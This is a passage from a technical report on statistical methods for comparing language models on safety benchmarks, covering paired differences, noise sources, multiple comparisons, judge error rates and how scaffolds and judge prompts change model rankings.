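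Suppose the 400 prompts in the refusal example were really 80 requests, each worded five ways, and that neither model's verdict ever depended on the wording. The rates would still be 85% and 80%, but there would be only 80 independent items, and the models would disagree on eight of them, split 6 to 2. The standard error of the difference would rise from 1.6 to 3.5 points, and its 95% interval would run from −1.8 to 11.8 points.

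McNemar's test has the same weakness because it assumes that the disagreements are independent. Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a cluster, so treating the 112 changed attempts in the comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as independent overstates the evidence. The conclusion still holds because 21 of the prompts whose majority verdict changed came from different groups, and all changed in the same direction.

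Miller suggests two ways to reduce the noise in each item's score. The evaluator can send each item to the model several times and average the results. On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the evaluator can instead score the probability the model gives to the correct answer, without sampling an answer. This removes the sampling noise entirely, but it also changes how the test is scored, which on some alignment benchmarks changes the score far more than noise does.

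Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it reduces random variation but can also change the refusal rate being measured. Suppose that a model's probability of refusing varies evenly between one-third and 1 across a set of prompts, and that each reply depends on a single token. At temperature 1, the model refuses two-thirds of the time on average. At temperature 0, it always refuses every prompt with a probability above one-half, and the rate rises to 75%. Miller gives this example for a true-or-false test.

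The last recommendation, a power calculation, shows whether a benchmark is large enough before anyone pays to run it. With one run per model, the smallest difference that a paired test detects 80% of the time is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(a-b)}{n}}$$

With the 400 prompts in the example, the smallest detectable difference is 4.4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,900 prompts if the models disagreed equally often. Miller's own example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and the guide suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Most commonly used refusal benchmarks contain fewer.

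### Item noise and sampling noise

Repeating each item reduces only the noise that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, Meta, December 2025) measures how large this sampling noise is and separates it from item noise, which comes from the choice of questions. (Wang calls sampling noise "prediction noise" and item noise "data noise".) The study covers more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills.

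In paired comparisons, sampling noise, which comes from randomness in the models' answers, was usually larger than item noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the item noise. It can't remove sampling noise, because the two models' random choices are unrelated. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from sampling.

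As a result, pairing and repetition work much better together than separately. The table shows Wang's estimates for two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions.

| Analysis | Smallest difference that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
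| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

The balance between sampling noise and item noise depends on the temperature. On one coding test, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, although the total hardly changed. Wang also found the total predictable enough for a rule of thumb, which is that with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the refusal example, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 points, and the actual figure is 1.6.

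Wang tested only whether answers were correct, and notes that the findings may not apply to other kinds of evaluation. For refusals, one can estimate the benefit of repetition from how often verdicts change between identical runs. If a share $d$ of each model's verdicts change, sampling contributes about $d$ to the variance of the paired difference. The rest of the 0.0975 in the refusal example is item noise, which repetition doesn't affect.

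| Verdicts that change between runs | Variance from sampling | Variance from items | Standard error, one run | Standard error, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.0775 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 6% | 0.060 | 0.0375 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

Larsen's small models were at or below about 6% at temperature 0 and at or above it at temperature 1. Five runs would therefore be worth the cost at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the money might be better spent on extra prompts.

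Whether item noise matters depends on the claim. If a regulator publishes a fixed list of requests that every model must refuse, the only uncertainty is whether the model would behave the same way on another run. If the claim is that one model is generally more likely to refuse harmful requests, leaving out item noise makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Comparing more than two models

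A table of benchmark results usually covers several models, and testing every pair makes a false alarm more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, so five benchmarks would require 75 comparisons. At a significance threshold of 5%, those would produce almost four false alarms on average even if all the models were equally safe.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, an August 2026 paper, extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models. It writes the score of model $m$ on item $i$ in a single harness as

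$$s_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{im}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, common to every model, and $\gamma_{im}$ is everything left over. Subtracting two models' scores on an item removes $\delta_i$, which is why pairing improves precision. With only two models, the method gives the same result as a paired test.

With more than two models, the evaluator first runs one overall test of whether any of them differ. If that test finds a difference, the evaluator compares individual pairs using a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 questions, testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%, and the overall test alone produced a false alarm 5%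 of the time.

The paper also compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without a correction, and three still did with one. Pairing made less difference here than in the refusal example. It reduced the standard errors by roughly a fifth, and an unpaired analysis also found five significant pairs. Question difficulty was apparently only moderately consistent across the six models, so there was less shared difficulty to remove.

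One of the three remaining results depended on the method of analysis. The difference between Mistral-7B and Yi-6B was significant in the corrected paired test, but in a second, equally reasonable analysis its p-value was 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Results this close are better reported as undecided than as a ranking.

Some recent papers correct for multiple tests. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran 40 paired tests and corrected for multiple testing twice, once across all 40 and once across the 28 planned before testing on the main set. It also reran some models with the same prompt and compared the two runs using McNemar's test. On one group of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second. Seven of the 18 verdicts changed, four away from rejection and three towards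 it, so the test rightly found no difference.

Evaluation data often have several levels, such as repeated attempts within items and items within categories. The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a framework that models these levels together. The institute argues that common methods overlook them and can make models look more or less capable than they are.

### What a valid pair requires

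Two results with the same item number are not necessarily a pair. Jarmak describes an error from her own work in which one version of a coding agent received the original code and the other received a modified copy. The tasks had the same names, but subtracting the scores no longer cancelled out task difficulty, so she treated the pairing as invalid.

For a safety benchmark, the two models need to share the following:

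- **Items.** Both models receive the same requests in the same wording, including any attack text around them.
- **Prompts.** The system prompt, added instructions and worked examples are the same. Each model still needs its own chat template.
- **Settings.** Temperature, length limit, tools and number of attempts match, and the evaluator decides in advance how to match reasoning modes that have no exact equivalent.
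- **Judge.** One version of the judge labels both sets of responses with the same instructions, preferably in mixed order and without the models' names.
- **Missing data.** The same rule covers empty, blocked and failed responses from both models.
- **Time.** The two runs are interleaved, so that requests to A alternate with requests to B.

The rule for handling missing data can change the result. Suppose that 12 of the 30 prompts that only A refused were empty responses that the harness counted as refusals. If the evaluator drops those prompts for both models, 18 prompts that only A refused and 10 that only B refused remain. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 2.1, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.7. Both analyses use valid pairs, but the first counts failed responses as a safety feature and the second ignores them. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results could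 easily pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

Interleaving the two models' runs protects the comparison from changes in anything they share, such as the judge. If A runs on Monday and B on Thursday, and the provider updates the judge on Wednesday, the update looks like a difference between the models. When the requests and the judging alternate between models, the update affects both about equally. The Gemini comparison described earlier sent both copies of each request at the same time for this reason. Interleaving can't help if a provider changes only one of the models, so Jarmak recommends recording the dates of the run whenever a provider offers no stable version.

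Identical settings also aren't necessarily fair. The maintainers of inspect_evals compare models without tuning the prompts to any of them. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this may still favour some models, because a prompt can happen to suit one better than another. This is an interaction between prompt and model, so using the same prompt for every model doesn't remove it.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

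A larger benchmark reduces the noise in a paired difference but doesn't change the interactions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows this for language model judges. The error in a comparison includes a term for how lenient or strict the judge is towards each model. That term's variance shrinks as the number of judges grows and doesn't depend on the number of items.

Suppose this leniency has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model. With one judge, it adds an error of about 2.8 points to the difference between two models. Combining this with the 1.6 points of ordinary noise in the refusal example gives a total of 3.2 points. Increasing the benchmark from 400 prompts to 40,000 reduces the total only to 2.8, while using four judges on the original 400 reduces it to 2.1. The usual paired interval leaves out the error from leniency, so with 40,000 prompts and one judge it would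 be about 0.6 points wide, when an interval that included this error would be about 11 points wide.

The evaluator can also ask the judge to compare the two models' responses directly instead of scoring each one. In Anand's data, which come from general benchmarks and not safety tests, direct comparison made the judge's effect on particular models very small. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to present each pair in both orders. Knowing that the judge found one response safer than another also doesn't tell the evaluator whether either was safe.

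Even with a perfect judge, a paired comparison can precisely measure the wrong quantity. Pairing does not ensure that each rate is a valid measurement, which is a condition Chouldechova and colleagues set. For example, GPT-6-Luna's refusals fell sharply without any rise in harmful answers, so a paired comparison of its refusals inside and outside the drug-research harness would have been precise but would not have measured harm.

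Wang gives a mathematical example that has a counterpart in safety. Suppose that model A gives harmful help 10% of the time on every prompt, while model B always gives it on half of the prompts and never on the others. Their harmful-response rates are 10% and 50%, so A looks safer by 40 points, and more items or repeats would only confirm this. But a user who tries each prompt seven times will get harmful help from A on 52% of the prompts, and after 22 tries each, on 90%. With B, the figure stays at 50% however often the user retries.

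## When a paired difference does not carry over to another harness

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes whatever a harness adds equally to both, but not effects that differ between the models. A paired difference therefore may not carry over to another harness. If model A refuses 5 points more often than model B in one harness, its lead in another may not be close to 5 points. The fact that pairing removes shared effects also doesn't mean that every unpaired comparison is untrustworthy.

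A paired difference carries over if the harness shifts both models' scores by the same amount, the judge makes the same errors on both models' responses, and effects are additive in percentage points.

### Whether a harness shifts both models equally

The 612-combination grid is a direct test, because all three models answered the same items under every combination of settings. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the settings in which each model scored higher. The smaller count, as a share of all the settings, is

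$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}$$

where $N_A$ is the number of settings in which A leads, $N_B$ the number in which B leads, and $N$ the total. If the order of the two models never reverses, $\rho$ is 0. If each model leads in half of the settings, it is 0.5.

For each benchmark, the table gives the count for the least stable pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared. The core settings leave out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, which are less standard than the other choices.

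| Benchmark | Settings against the majority | Orders seen | Against the majority, core settings | Orders seen, core settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 | 5 | 11 of 27 | 4 |
| BBQ | 21 of 48 | 4 | 11 of 27 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 | 5 | 12 of 27 | 4 |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 | 6 | 9 of 27 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 | 3 | 0 of 9 | 2 |

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models reversed order. On XSTest, an evaluator could get any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. Five of the six rankings were available within the core settings, and the sixth required a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair came out in each order about half the time.

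When Li and colleagues dropped every XSTest setting in which the parser failed on more than 5% of any model's responses, all six orders of the models still appeared in the remaining 39 settings, so broken runs don't explain the reversals. Noise may explain some of them, because the count includes reversals of any size, and a lead of one item out of 295 is a third of a percentage point. But even a one-item reversal means that a gap seen in another setting had closed.

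The order of the models held in two cases. When the harness scored TruthfulQA by the probabilities of fixed options, the three models ranked in the same order in all 12 settings. With free-text answers, results in up to 13 of 36 settings differed from the majority, so part of the instability on TruthfulQA comes from mixing the two scoring paths. On CrowS-Pairs, no pair of models changed order within the core settings (the second order in the table comes from a tie). Each case involves only one scoring path and a handful of settings, so together they only modestly support the idea that paired differences carry over between similar harnesses.

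The models in that grid were small, but Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found the same problem in much larger ones. The study ran six leading models, in their February 2026 versions, on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps:

- ReAct lets the model reason and call simple tools, such as a calculator.
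- The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model, which criticises the first copy's answer.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and has a final copy combine the results.

Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them. The clearest reversal of effects came from a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each item is a multiple-choice question from a user who has already expressed an opinion, and the score is the share of answers that don't simply agree with the user. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same items. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, gives the levels behind these changes:

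| | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Opus minus Llama | +38.0 | +2.4 |

With about 500 items, a 2.4-point difference could easily be noise. A sound paired comparison using direct requests would have found the 38-point lead but given almost no information about how the two models compare inside map-reduce.

The overall scores, which average the benchmarks, show reversals too. Subtracting the models' scores within each scaffold gives these differences in points:

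| Pair | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 minus Llama 4 | +18.2 | +13.8 | +13.1 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 minus Llama 4 | +6.4 | +3.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 minus Llama 4 | +3.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −12.8 |

Even if we ignore the pairing, each of these differences has a standard error of about 1.3 points. DeepSeek's small lead over Llama with direct requests is therefore probably real, and its large deficit under map-reduce is certainly real.

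Evaluators who check only that a new harness leaves the average score unchanged, as is common, can miss a change in the difference between two models. The multi-agent scaffold (see the multi-agent column) lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points over the six models, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating a scaffold as harmless. But it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama's by 3.8, which changed the difference between them by 7.7 points.

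Some of these shifts may be real changes in behaviour, but Gringras traced much of the map-reduce effect to a plain feature of the software. The step that splits up the question usually dropped the multiple-choice options. Of 423 recorded prompts to the copies that answered the parts, only eight contained any sign of the options. (Some of the original questions had no options to lose.) To test the explanation, Gringras put the options back for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

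| Safe responses out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

DeepSeek's score fell much more than Llama's when the options were missing. On these items, DeepSeek went from 2 points ahead of Llama to 21 points behind, then back to 1 point behind when the options were restored. The missing options, a software quirk that an evaluator might never notice, therefore account for most of that reversal. They don't account for everything, since Llama recovered none of its loss. The version with options also added an instruction to consider them, which may have helped some models more than others.

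Wording alone can have a similar effect. In a further experiment on 300 BBQ items, Gringras kept the chain of steps and changed only how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. The most insistent wording lowered Opus's accuracy from 96.3% to 94.0% and Mistral's from 88.7% to 66.7%, so the gap between them grew from 7.6 to 27.3 points. It also moved GPT-5.2 from 0.7 points ahead of Llama 4 to 8 points behind. The insistent prompts led models to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. These results are descriptive, because Gringras didn't run the statistical tests planned for them.

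Changing the answer format also moved different models by different amounts. Five of the models answered 220 items twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in their own words. On the three safety benchmarks in this experiment, the average score rose by 4.8 points (BBQ), 5.7 points (TruthfulQA) and 19.6 points (sycophancy) when the options were removed. These are the results for sycophancy:

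| | Multiple choice | Own words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

On the 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. With so few items, each gap is uncertain on its own, but the 30-point swing is about 2.6 standard errors even if the analysis ignores the pairing. Part of the swing may come from the scoring, because a text-matching rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the answers given without options. That judge wasn't uniformly lenient, since scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 9.2 points without the options.

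This study calls for caution because one person ran it and Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, built much of the software. Dropping Opus from the analysis still leaves strong evidence that scaffolds affect models differently. The numbers have also changed between versions, with the format gap on BBQ falling from 16.2 points in the earlier post to 4.8 in the revised paper. The overall scores mix four definitions of a safe response, and Gringras estimates the reliability of such a composite at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

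The study also provides some support for paired differences. ReAct changed no model's overall score by more than 2.8 points. When Gringras gave the whole question to three copies of a model and combined their answers, scores hardly changed within either format. The number of right or safe multiple-choice answers was 772 of 1,100 both with and without this step, and the number of right or safe free-text answers was 837 compared with 843. Harnesses that pass on the complete question in the same format may well preserve most differences between models, but an evaluator has to inspect the text the model received to know whether a harness does this.

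### Whether the judge makes the same errors on both models

Rearranging the formula given earlier for a judge's measured rate gives

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the true harmful-response rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags.

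If the judge has the same error rates on models A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$\text{measured}_A - \text{measured}_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$$

The false alarms cancel, much as an overall harness effect does. The difference shrinks, but it keeps its sign as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. In the audio study described earlier, the judge caught 98.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe ones, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.5. With a judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, it would appear as 6. Two harnesses with different judges can therefore report different gaps between the same two models, even when each judge has the same error rates for both models.

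If the error rates differ between the models, the false alarms no longer cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally harmful systems and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The error rates in the table are derived from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
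| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured harmful-response rate | 46% | 60% |

System A looks 14 points safer, but the judge's errors account for the entire difference. Neither a larger benchmark nor a check that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would reveal this. With these error rates, the measured difference is 0.6 times the true difference, minus 14 points, so System A could be up to 23 points more harmful than B and still look safer.

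Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often misread a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare for other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own outputs. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system, and note that studies of attacks rarely do this.

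A harness can change a judge's errors by changing how responses look. Gringras compared the study's main judge, a language model, with a keyword-based rule for spotting refusals. Models explain themselves at length inside a scaffold, and the rule tended to count refusals written this way as partial compliance. Using the rule instead of the main judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. So a judge that treats two models alike when they answer directly may treat them differently when they answer inside a scaffold.

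Two success rates aren't comparable if they measure different things, even if the judge's error rates are equal for both. Measuring the same thing is one of the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for a comparison. In one published comparison they examine, one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. But the first method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to be harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time. So although the model, requests and judge were the same for both methods, the comparison didn't show which was more effective.

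The test prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, taken from another published benchmark, with the company policy they were meant to violate. A helpful answer would clearly break the policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A paired difference on such prompts could be precise and repeatable but mostly measure a difference in how cautious the two models are about legitimate questions.

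### Whether effects add up in percentage points

Even if a stricter judge were equally strict on two models, it could change the gap between them, because it would change more verdicts for a model whose responses are often borderline. The experiment in which one judge assessed the same responses with 12 differently worded prompts shows how much the gap can change. The table gives Zhang's harmful-response rates for three of the models and two differences calculated from them.

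| Judge's prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek minus GLM | GLM minus Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, expert, 1 | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Claims, expert, 2 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Claims, expert, 3 | 33.3% | 21.1% | 18.7% | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Claims, plain, 1 | 21.1% | 13.8% | 10.1% | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Claims, plain, 2 | 17.8% | 11.9% | 8.3% | 5.9 | 3.6 |
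| Claims, plain, 3 | 35.1% | 26.6% | 19.4% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Whole, expert, 1 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 14.0 | −1.8 |
| Whole, expert, 2 | 23.0% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 10.1 | −0.2 |
| Whole, expert, 3 | 37.4% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole, plain, 1 | 31.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Whole, plain, 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Whole, plain, 3 | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 14.5 | 1.2 |

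("Claims" means that the judge checked each claim separately, "whole" that it assessed the response as a whole. "Expert" means that the prompt cast the judge as a safety expert, and the numbers are the three wordings.)

DeepSeek has a higher rate than GLM under all 12 prompts, so the sign of the difference carries over, but its size varies threefold, from 5.0 to 15.3 points, with the same models, items, responses and judge. Reports that DeepSeek is "5 points worse" and "15 points worse" could therefore both be correct.

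Some of this variation comes from the choice of percentage points as the scale. An alternative is the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of a harmful response by the other's:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

The odds ratio for DeepSeek and GLM runs from about 1.5 to 2.3. This range understates the variation because an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the fair comparison uses its logarithm, which is 0 when the models are equal. The logarithm runs from 0.40 to 0.84, a factor of 2.1, compared with 3 on the original scale. Changing the scale therefore removes some of the variation, but most of it remains. The rest probably comes from real interactions between the judge's prompt and the models, such as DeepSeek giving more of the kind of answer that is judged harmful only under some prompts.

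The difference between GLM and Sonnet changes sign in the table. GLM is always worse when the judge checks each claim separately, by 3.8 points on average, but the average difference is less than a tenth of a point when the judge assesses the response as a whole. Neither method is obviously wrong, so whether GLM appears to give more harmful responses than Sonnet depends on a detail that results tables normally leave out. Sonnet was also the judge. Only two of the 15 pairs among the six models ever changed order, and both included Sonnet. This might be a coincidence, since Sonnet's scores are close to those of its neighbours, but it is a reason not to let a model judge a comparison that includes it.

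Paired differences carry over least well when one model's score is close to 0% or 100%. MiniMax M2's harmful-response rate was between 0.0% and 4.2% under every prompt, so a stricter prompt had little effect on it, while DeepSeek's rate had room to rise. The difference between them ranges from 12.7 to 37.0 points and mostly reflects DeepSeek's own score, so pairing removed almost none of the variation between prompts.

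An odds ratio is no better when a rate is near zero. For DeepSeek and MiniMax, it ranges from about 6 to 119 across prompts and has no finite value for the prompt under which MiniMax scored 0.0%. In several cases MiniMax's rate was 0.5%, or about two responses out of 400. If the judge had scored one response differently, the odds ratio would have roughly doubled or fallen by a third.

Ceilings cause the opposite problem by making different models look alike. In multiple-choice form, the five models in Gringras's format experiment scored between 90.0% and 96.7% on BBQ. When they answered in their own words, all five scored at least 97.5%, and GPT-5.2 trailed Opus by 0.8 points instead of 5.8. The models may be about equally unbiased, with the multiple-choice format exaggerating their differences, or the open questions may be too easy to reveal a real difference. The open-ended scores are too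 close to the 100% maximum to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether pairing is the only way

The claim is also too strict in one respect, because some differences are so large that no plausible change of harness would reverse them. An evaluator can compare such scores without pairing, and can use the 12 judge prompts to count how often this happens. If two laboratories each tested one model, using different prompts from the set, they could still order the models correctly if the ranges of the two models' scores across the 12 prompts didn't overlap.

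The ranges don't overlap for five of the 15 pairs, such as DeepSeek (13.3% to 37.5%) and GPT-4.1 (3.2% to 5.2%), so these pairs don't reverse even when the two models have different prompts. Using the same prompt for both models adds eight more pairs that never reverse, for a total of 13. This count treats the 400 behaviours as fixed. When Zhang resampled them, the order of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax, which had tied under one prompt, changed between prompts about half the time, while DeepSeek's place as the least safe model was stable.

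The 12 prompts differ only in wording, so a comparison between two real harnesses would need a larger gap. One way to set the threshold is by how far each score could plausibly move. If changing the harness could shift either score by up to 10 points, an unpaired gap of more than 20 points is enough to establish the order. On TruthfulQA, where one model's score ranged over 55 points, practically no gap would be enough. Each benchmark therefore needs its own threshold, and for many benchmarks nobody has measured the range.

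Laboratories can also compare scores from separate runs by sharing the whole setup. If two laboratories use the same open weights, code version, items, settings and judge, one can test model A in March and the other can test model B in September, and their results are about as comparable as if they had run both models together. This still requires a common harness.

The setup has to match in every detail that affects the score. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a joint exercise in late 2024 by the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. All three ran GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, on the same model with eight worked examples in the prompt, but got different results. They eventually traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted answers and how many tokens it allowed. Some mismatches matter less. When Li and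 colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of their models under a few settings, the three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 cases.

Hosted models are harder to share, because the laboratory doesn't control which model answers its requests. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Removing them raised the average score on direct requests from 29.2% to 33.8%.

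If evaluators know how often a judge errs on each model, they can correct the scores and don't need the errors to match. Applying the correction described earlier to the two equally harmful systems gives

$$\frac{0.46-0.16}{0.76-0.16} = \frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = 0.50$$

and the spurious 14-point gap disappears. The two systems could even have had different judges. The price is precision. Suppose that each system answered 400 prompts, and that people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each to estimate the error rates. The corrected difference would then have a standard error of about 9 points, so its 95% interval would extend about 17 points either way. The correction is most useful for large samples and for judges that make few mistakes. It also removes only the judge's errors, and any effect of the harness on the responses themselves stays in the scores.

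### Linking two harnesses through a reference model

An evaluator can also connect two harnesses by running a third model in both. Suppose that A ran in harness $h$, B ran in harness $g$, and a reference model R ran in both. Subtracting R's score from each model's score within its own harness, and then subtracting the results, gives

$$(Y_{Ah} - Y_{Rh}) - (Y_{Bg} - Y_{Rg}) = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Rh}) - (\gamma_{Bg} - \gamma_{Rg}) + \text{noise}$$

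in the notation of the additive model. The overall harness effects cancel, although A and B never ran in the same harness. But there are now four interaction terms where an ordinary paired difference has two, and the noise comes from four scores instead of two.

The judge prompts offer a test of how well this works. Take DeepSeek's rate under the last prompt in the long table (37.5%) and GLM's under the first (7.9%). The raw difference is 29.6 points, about twice as large as it should be, since the difference is 7.4 points when both models have the first prompt and 14.5 when both have the last. Each of the other four models can serve as the reference:

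| Reference model | Rate, first prompt | Rate, last prompt | DeepSeek minus GLM after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 21.8% | 13.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 16.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 28.3 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 31.7 points |

Using Sonnet or Kimi as the reference brings the difference close to its proper range. Using GPT-4.1 barely helps, and using MiniMax makes the error slightly worse. Kimi and GPT-4.1 had the same rate under the first prompt, so an evaluator couldn't have told from that score that Kimi was the better reference. A good reference is one whose rate shifts between harnesses as the other models' rates do. An evaluator who ran several references would see them disagree here, which is a clear sign not to trust the link.

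AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades a system against a reference system instead of by its absolute score alone. A relative grade protects against changes that affect both systems by the same factor. For example, if a new version of the judge doubled both harmful-response rates, their ratio would stay the same.

Whether the rates actually change in proportion depends on which model is the reference. With GLM as the reference, DeepSeek's harmful-response rate is 1.3 to 1.9 times GLM's, depending on the judge's prompt. That ratio is steadier than the difference in points. But if the boundary between two grades were 1.5 times the reference's rate, DeepSeek would get the better grade with two of the prompts and the worse grade with the other ten. With GPT-4.1 as the reference, the ratio ranges from 3.9 to 7.2, because GPT-4.1's rate is low and hardly changes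 between prompts.

A reference also has to stay the same over time. A provider can change a hosted model without renaming it, which would shift every grade based on it even if the systems under test hadn't changed. An open-weight model is safer because the evaluator can keep a copy and rerun it whenever the harness or the judge changes. As models improve, though, newer ones may give so few harmful responses that their rates are near zero while the old reference's rate is not, and the same change in the harness would then affect them differently. Replacing the reference solves that problem, but new grades can't be compared with older ones unless the evaluator runs the old and new references together at least once.
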